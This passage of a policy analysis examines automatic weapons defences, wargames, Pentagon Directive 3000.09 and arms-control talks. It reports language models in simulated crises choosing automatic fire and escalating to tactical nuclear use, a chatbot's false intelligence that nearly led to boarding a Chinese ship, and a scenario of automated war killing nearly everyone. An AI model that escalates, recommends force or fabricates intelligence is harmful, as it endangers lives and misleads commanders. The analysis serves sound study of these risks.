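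Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, used a design better suited to finding causes. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American surveillance aircraft. Four teams, chosen at random, learned that it was a Predator drone. In an otherwise identical scenario, the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people aboard had died.

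All three teams that lost a crewed aircraft recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams that lost a crewed aircraft is one in 35. That is decent evidence from such a small study. The MC-12 also costs more than the drone, at about $17 million compared with $4 million, but the four deaths are a much more likely explanation for the difference.

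Lin-Greenberg points to a real case that looks similar. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. He accepts that repeated drone losses could still lead to retaliation, especially by a country that has few drones.

The game did not test automatic defence, since people chose every response and Katunia never replied, but it is relevant to the multipliers in the model. A government may only protest if it loses a machine, but drop bombs if it loses four people. A false trigger is therefore much less likely to start a wider fight if the weapon can hit only uncrewed objects. Automatic retaliation would remove this restraint unless programmers included it.

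### Language models in crisis games

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing an automatic defence. In its game, an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The players advised the US president on the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, and one option was to let it fire automatically. In the second half, the weapon killed members of the Chinese militia, and the players had to deal with China's response. The researchers ran the game with 107 national security experts in 21 teams, then had language models simulate 80 games with teams of six.

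GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the teams of human experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 was more likely than the experts to use it only for automatic targeting. Per 100 games, GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire about 19 more times than GPT-4, and chose to fire at the Chinese vessels about 23 more times.

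The president's priorities were to protect American personnel, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 unexpectedly became more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. It may have been following the first priority at the expense of the last, as a human adviser could also do. The simulated discussions were poor, with hardly any disagreement. Describing the players as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

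Both models are very old, so their particular preferences matter less than the fact that they gave different advice about automatic fire despite coming from the same company. Telling the human experts that the weapon's crew was well trained had no detectable effect on their choices, although 21 teams may be too few to reveal a small effect.

The researchers scripted the accident, so it happened to every team, including those that had advised against automatic fire. The game therefore cannot show how often an automatic weapon would cause a crisis.

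Other studies gave the models more power but had less to do with automatic defence. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries, and found some escalation with all five models. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play nuclear crises against each other, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in nearly all the games. Those results are worrying for anyone who wants AI to advise a president. But the models took turns and wrote out their reasoning, whereas a ship's gun reacts within seconds by rules set beforehand.

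AI advice can also fail by looking too mild. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game in which a team playing China faced one American security council made up of people and another run by AI. The China team backed down against the people, who seemed readier to fight. It attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan, when it faced the AI, which had signalled a preference for minimising confrontation. One comparison proves very little, but it suggests that a less aggressive machine does not always make war less likely.

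None of these games had two automatic defences reacting to each other in real time, the situation the flash-war argument describes. Navies could test the argument fairly cheaply by connecting two ships' combat simulators and introducing a false track. They may already have done so in secret.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

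According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not notice the mistake, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

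According to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), military aircraft were in the air and armed teams were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report. They called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was really carrying, and that US Central Command did not immediately comment.

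One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is possible but probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding at sea in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the ship's crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

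In this incident, a chatbot gave a person bad advice and other people acted on it. No weapon fired automatically, and the ship was not attacking anyone. The mistake was caught because preparing a boarding gave somebody time to ask where the claim had come from. An automatic weapon would not have allowed that time, and the same kind of mistake could reach an automatic defence through the officer who sets its limits. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the US military has no standard guidelines across its services for catching AI targeting mistakes.

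### Red lines written into software

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which automatic defence policies lead to a war that kills almost everyone. The paper presents this as one of several possibilities to avoid, not as a forecast.

The scenario begins with robots making each country less reliant on trade, so governments have less to lose from quarrelling and prepare more for war. This could happen, but advanced weapons depend on chips whose production is spread across many countries, so the early stages of automation might make states more dependent on each other. The rest of the scenario doesn't depend much on this step, since countries that trade heavily have gone to war before.

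Armies could replace soldiers with drones, eventually tens of millions of them, and hand control to AI because people cannot coordinate so many. Uncrewed boats and aircraft already do a growing share of the fighting around Ukraine, and the planners of Golden Dome, the US missile defence project, expect to need heavy automation. But governments could automate the control of drone swarms without automating the decision to attack another country.

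The critical step in the scenario is the leaders' decision to write "red lines" into the drones' software, so that crossing one triggers an attack. They do this partly to look tough in negotiations. That is believable, because a threat is more credible when the leader making it can't back out, and players in RAND's wargame used autonomous settings in much this way. Leaders also have good reasons not to do it. An adversary who knows the red line knows exactly how far he can go, and because the attack is automatic, a third party or a lost patrol could start a war. Even the Soviet Union most likely kept officers in Perimeter, its nuclear retaliation system.

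After that, one violation sets off a response that crosses another red line, and the exchange spreads. This is the response model with a·b above 1, repeated on many borders. Critch and Tsimerman assume that the policies are narrow at first but "overly zealous in their counterattacks". Under that assumption the fighting grows, but it would stop growing between any two countries if one of them automated only interception.

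The scenario then requires leaders to fail to stop the fighting, because stopping it is technically difficult and would make them look weak. A past case gives some reason to hope that they would succeed. In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. More than 100 Americans suffered brain injuries, but none died, and the United States did not strike back. Both governments had hours to decide against further attacks. They would not have had that time if software had counted the missiles and fired back within seconds.

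The last step, from general war to the death of nearly everyone, has the least support. Drones run out of fuel and ammunition, and the factories and power stations that support them would be early targets. Killing most of humanity would probably take nuclear or biological weapons, which the scenario does not include. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on whether countries could still retaliate after an attack. A government confident that its submarines would survive has little reason to let software launch weapons within seconds.

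The full scenario is therefore unlikely, but a smaller version is plausible. It requires only two hostile neighbours with automatic return fire, a false trigger, and a few minutes when nobody in authority understands what is happening. Hundreds or thousands of people could die before either government had met to discuss it, and both governments would face public anger.

### An incidents-at-sea agreement for machines

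The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a slower version of this problem in 1972. Through the 1960s their crews had harassed each other at sea, passing dangerously close and pointing weapons at each other. In May 1967 Soviet ships collided with the destroyer USS Walker on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the carrier USS Essex. Any of these incidents could have been mistaken for the start of an attack.

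The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in Moscow in May 1972, required ships watching each other to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision. It banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. The two sides also agreed to warn mariners of dangerous exercises, normally three to five days ahead, and to meet every year to review incidents. Navy officers ran these meetings, which helped keep complaints out of the newspapers.

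The agreement seems to have worked fairly well. Serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings continued even when relations were very bad. But the agreement could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" on the same model. Velez-Green had earlier called for states to agree on proper uses of autonomous weapons and on consequences for violators. Such an agreement is attractive because rivals can accept it without giving up any weapons, and because both would suffer from an accidental battle.

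The 1972 agreement would be hard to copy because it regulated things a captain could see, such as whether another ship was too close or had turned its guns. Nobody can see from outside whether a gun is in automatic mode, and a navy is unlikely to let a rival inspect its software. A government could agree to keep its return fire under human control and then change the setting within hours.

An agreement would therefore do better to regulate behaviour. It could forbid uncrewed vessels to fire at crewed ships, or require them to stay a certain distance away. The parties could see a violation even if they could not tell what had caused it. They could also ban acts especially likely to provoke an automatic response, such as flying a drone at a warship on an attack course. In 2014 more than 20 navies, including those of China, Japan, South Korea and the United States, adopted a voluntary code that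 discourages aiming fire-control radars at ships and aircraft. It did not prevent the dispute between Japan and South Korea four years later, when the two could not agree on whether the radar had been on.

Signals are another difficulty, because the 1972 agreement relied on flags, lights and radio calls that the other crew would understand. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a confrontation. Language models have improved greatly since then and could easily interpret a radio message saying that a shot was an accident. But the software would also have to judge whether the message was true, since an attacker could send the same one to gain a few seconds. A simple rule might work better: after such a message, the defence keeps intercepting but holds its return fire until a person has spoken to the other side. An attacker would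 then gain less from lying, and an exchange that began by accident could end after a single shot.

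## Technical limits and government rules

Engineers can build several limits into an automatic defence, such as making it wait for a person before it returns fire. Each limit prevents a particular kind of mistake, but nearly all of them reduce the defender's protection.

| Limit | Mistake it helps prevent | What the defender gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed sectors, heights and hours | Firing towards airways or friendly ships, or after a war has ended | Automatic cover in those places and at those times |
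| Objects only | Shooting farmers, refugees or people who are surrendering | Automatic fire at infantry |
| A cap on rounds or responses | Firing on at wreckage, or feeding an exchange of fire | Protection once decoys have used up the cap |
| Agreement between different sensors | Firing because of a fault or false signal in one of them | Some real attacks that one sensor misses |
| Shutdown when identification fails | Firing at friends who cannot answer | The automatic mode, if an enemy can jam the IFF |
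| Logs | Repeating a mistake that nobody understood | Very little, though an enemy may capture them |
| A human decision before any counterattack | Hitting the wrong shooter, or starting a wider fight | Time, in which the launcher may fire again |

A gun can be barred from firing in one sector with little loss of coverage. A frigate 130 metres long, sailing 2 km from the ship with the gun, fills at most 4 degrees of the horizon. Adding a margin of 3 degrees on each side gives a closed sector of 10 degrees, less than 3 per cent of the full circle. A limit like this might have saved the officer who died on USS Iwo Jima. But the closed sector has to move with the frigate, so if the data link fails, it will be in the wrong place. Physical end-stops on the gun don't need data, but they can't follow another ship.

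A cap on the number of targets is the easiest limit to exploit. If a gun may engage only five targets before a person renews its permission, an attacker can send five cheap drones and then a missile. Limiting the rounds per target is safer, but a tight limit lets more missiles through. If each burst stops a missile 70 per cent of the time, a cap of one burst lets 30 per cent through, while a cap of two lets 9 per cent through.

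Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false triggers but misses more attacks than relying on one. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree can reduce both. Suppose each sensor detects 95 per cent of missiles and misreads one harmless track in 10,000, and their errors are independent. Two sensors that must agree detect about 90 per cent of missiles, while a two-of-three rule detects about 99 per cent and misreads about three harmless tracks in 100 million.

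| Rule for firing | Missiles missed | Harmless tracks misread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 1 in 100 million |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 3 in 100 million |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree gives fewer false alarms and fewer missed threats than a single sensor, if the sensors fail independently. Real sensors do worse because fog can blind two cameras at once and the same interference can fool two radars. A radar, a thermal camera and a receiver that detects the missile's own radar are closer to independent than three radars.

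A system can shut down when it loses identification only if it detects the loss, and on USS Gettysburg the sailors did not know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed. The equipment could test itself by regularly querying a transponder at a known position, such as the one on the ship's own helicopter. It also makes sense to shut down only the functions that depend on IFF, so that an enemy gains much less by jamming it. A crew could keep automatic fire against fast objects just above the waves and return to human approval for everything that might be an aircraft.

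Requiring a person to approve a counterattack gives the attacker time to fire more missiles. If a launcher can fire every ten seconds and a person takes 30 seconds to approve return fire, the defence faces three extra missiles. If it stops each one 90 per cent of the time, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one gets through. At 99 per cent, the chance falls to 3 per cent, so a navy with good interceptors can accept the delay. Engineers can make the approval requirement hard to bypass by putting return fire on a separate circuit with its own key, like the Aegis switch that cuts the current to the weapons.

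### Testing, and the events it misses

The main U.S. rule on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires engineers to check that a weapon's hardware and software work as designed, test whether its computers withstand attack, and look for unexpected behaviour. Testers must then try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. After it enters service, the armed forces must keep watching for changes in its design or surroundings that require more tests.

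Firing at real targets is expensive, so most trials take place in simulation. A system can pass a very large number of trials and still make errors often enough to kill people, as Patriot's record in 2003 suggests. Combinations of faults make the problem worse. Twenty conditions that can each be normal or faulty give about a million combinations. At one minute per combination, a single computer would need two years to try them all, although a thousand computers could finish within a day.

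Testers can avoid most of that work, because eight well-chosen runs are enough to try every pair of the twenty conditions in all four combinations. But at least five things went wrong around Gettysburg on the same evening, including the data link, the IFF and a radar plane's radar. If five faults were independent and each was present 5 per cent of the time, all five would coincide in about one hour out of 3.2 million. In practice one busy night can cause several of them, so they coincide more often, but still too seldom for a sea trial to catch.

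Simulation could also cover every group of five. It is harder for testers to identify all twenty conditions beforehand and simulate each one correctly. For example, they would leave out an IFF fault that nobody had noticed.

Updates also make old tests less useful. The directive requires the services to retest changed software and to confirm that they can reprogram a system's algorithms quickly. Both requirements are reasonable, but a navy that retrains a classifier every month to recognise new drones will never gather years of experience with any one version. One remedy is to let the classifier change but keep a small, fixed set of speed, height and sector limits that it cannot override and that testers can study for years.

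Testing also takes staff and money. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

### What Directive 3000.09 exempts

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can choose targets and fire at them without further input from an operator. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, such as Phalanx in automatic mode. It also covers weapons with both automatic and manual modes, even if their crews never use the automatic one.

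The directive does not ban any weapon. As a general standard, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that a decision about when, where and why to use the weapon can meet this standard, without manual control of each shot. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator.

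Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before they enter service. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. For crewed ships and staffed bases, the exemption has several conditions:

| Condition | What it excludes |
| --- | --- |
| An operator supervises the weapon | A weapon that nobody can stop before it does unacceptable damage |
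| It selects materiel targets | A gun that picks out people, such as an armed border sensor |
| It provides local defence | Probably a shield over a whole country |
| It protects an installation with personnel or a platform with people aboard | An unstaffed depot, or an empty stretch of fence |
| It intercepts | Return fire and retaliation |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | A lone slow drone that the crew has minutes to examine |

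These conditions fit the case for automatic fire fairly well, because they allow it without senior review where people are in danger and there is too little time, or there are too many targets, for an operator to handle. The condition on materiel is the weakest, because military materiel includes aircraft, ships and tanks, which usually have people inside. A system that mistook a crewed jet for a missile and shot it down would still have selected a materiel target.

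A weapon that meets the conditions for exemption still needs testing, trained operators and a legal review. But the exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and they make and record that judgement themselves. Commanders need specific approval to use the weapon outside that intended use later.

#### Uncrewed vessels and remote networks

A separate exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels is much looser. It still requires that an operator supervise the weapon and that the weapon select materiel targets. But it does not require the weapon to intercept anything, and it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. On a literal reading, a weapon that protects an empty boat by firing at a crewed patrol boat could avoid senior review, while the same weapon on a destroyer with 300 sailors could not. This is backwards, since losing an empty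 boat is more acceptable than losing a crewed ship.

Soon after the 2023 revision, Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. The simplest fix would be to copy the words "to intercept" from the rule for crewed ships.

The 2023 revision also extended the exemption for bases to networked defences, in which the weapon stands somewhere other than the base it protects. The directive gives no explicit instruction for what happens if the network fails and the distant supervisor can no longer see or stop the weapon, and it should. Breaking Defense takes the revision to mean that the weapon may still fire, but that reading is doubtful because the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets operators intervene, which a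 supervisor cannot do without a working link.

#### Mines, cyberattacks and targeting software

The directive does not apply to mines or to autonomous cyber capabilities, such as the proposed MonsterMind software, which would have counterattacked foreign computers. A gun that fires at whoever crosses a line would need senior review under the directive, but a mine triggered the same way would not. Other laws and policies may still apply to mines and cyber capabilities.

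CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies another possible gap, arguing that officials still apply the directive mainly to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike is increasingly made in software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many weapons. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include that software. This would be sensible for large missile defences, where one program may choose the targets for dozens of launchers.

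It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the senior review, if at all. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed one. Either no programme had the features that require a review, or officials had waived the requirement, as the Deputy Secretary of Defense may do "in cases of urgent military need". By 2023 the Pentagon would no longer comment on specific weapons. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

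### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year to keep up with AI.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plans for a new drone command as of 2 December and does not mention a revised directive. A revision could exist without being public, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but not to tell anyone else.

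Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both by autonomous weapons and by people acting on an AI system's targeting advice. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately provoke accidents. He argued that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would therefore have good reason to attempt a false trigger even if it destroyed nothing of military value. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and no public reply appears to exist.

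The directive allows supervised weapons to fire without a person's approval, and Phalanx could do so decades before the directive existed. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", which is wrong if it means that a person approves every engagement.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The military does have a strong incentive, since its pilots' safety depends on air defences that recognise friendly aircraft. But the US Army had the same incentive in 2003, and Patriot was still poor at identifying friendly aircraft, a problem that training exercises had already exposed. Horowitz also thinks Congress could help by writing the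 human role in decisions about force into law.

#### What Congress has proposed

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted a draft as part of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. Liang reports that it would require autonomous weapons to allow supervision and termination, to have a fail-safe route to manual control, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which would rule out an American version of Perimeter that launched without officers.

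The most useful part for automatic defences may be a plan to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those reports, combined with the hours each weapon spends in automatic mode, could help produce the first decent accident rate.

The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The bill still seemed unfinished in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in it.

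#### Counter-drone weapons

Hegseth has been trying to get counter-drone weapons into service faster. In a September memo, he told officials to treat delays in approving them as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He also put a task force in charge of keeping hazard assessments and technical data for the services to share, which could improve safety reviews if each service no longer has to start from nothing.

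Under a corrected version of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected version also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a specific deputy general counsel.

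The memo concerns approvals rather than who fires, and many counter-drone weapons only jam. Still, the record-keeping is one-sided. Anyone deciding whether to fire should weigh the harm from a missed attack against the harm from a wrong shot, but this rule gives officials a reason to consider mainly missed attacks. That is riskier over American bases than in a war zone, because most aircraft near the bases are harmless. Officials could correct the imbalance by also recording what each approval might put at risk.

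### Anthropic and missile defence

Software suppliers can set their own limits. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

Whether a safeguard like this would block missile defence depends on the meaning of "fully autonomous". The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop, as distinct from weapons that a person monitors and can halt. By that definition, a supervised missile defence would be allowed. If the phrase covered everything the directive calls autonomous, it would include a ship's gun in automatic mode. A language model would be too slow to run that gun, but it might help plan a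 larger defence or sort the objects it tracks. A contract could avoid a dispute over the phrase by listing the permitted defensive uses, such as supervised interception of uncrewed objects.

NSPM-11 makes such limits harder to keep because it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) describes the provision as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and notes that many people see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

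### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own rules. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires a review whenever the armed forces buy or modify such a weapon.

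A lawyer reviewing an automatic gun has to ask what targets the software will select, how often it will be wrong, and in what surroundings, whereas most questions about an ordinary rifle's targets can be left to the soldier. The lawyer may conclude that the gun is lawful only under certain conditions, for example in open sea but not beside an air route. These conditions only matter if they reach the officer who chooses the settings, so they belong in the software or the crew's manual as well as in a legal file.

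Article 36 reviews have some weaknesses. Each state judges its own weapons, may strongly want to acquire them, and has no duty to publish the results. Article 36 also concerns new weapons, and a software update may not seem to create one. If an update lets a gun that recognised only missiles recognise people, the gun needs a fresh review, even though its hardware has not changed. A lawyer also cannot approve in advance a captain's decision to switch the gun on during a particular crisis.

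### The Red Cross proposal and existing defences

Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target people. The treaty would limit the types of target that other autonomous weapons could attack, and how long, where and on what scale forces could use them. Forces could use them only in places without civilians or civilian objects, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

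Phalanx could probably meet these limits if its crew set it to fire at fast objects just above the waves, for a few hours, in open sea and under supervision. An armed border sensor in automatic mode could not meet them because it selects people as targets. It is less clear whether a ship's defence that relies on a trained classifier could, because nobody can fully predict how it will respond to unfamiliar objects, and governments have not agreed on how much unpredictability to allow.

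Some governments want any treaty to leave existing defences alone. Russia has argued in the UN talks that states should not class highly automated systems already in service as needing urgent restriction. In 2018, China proposed defining the weapons at issue by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn by themselves. Hardly any ship's gun has either feature, so the definition would exempt nearly all of them.

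The Red Cross proposal would also allow most ship defences, so the disagreement over them is mainly about the conditions. An exemption for "defensive" weapons could cover return fire at a crewed boat, or a gun that guards a border against refugees. An exemption for supervised interception of uncrewed objects would still allow the defences navies need most, and would be much harder to extend to other uses.

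### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument", and will decide only at the end whether to recommend a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

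Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had already reported both countries' resistance in September.

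Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

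Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback, and the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Both views are defensible, because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but any one state can still block it. Nothing changes for ships' automatic defences before 2028.

Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with the landmine ban. That would remove the American and Russian vetoes, but both countries could stay out, and their navies have many of the world's automatic guns. A treaty among other states could still stop its members from putting these guns on their borders, where the case for them is weaker.
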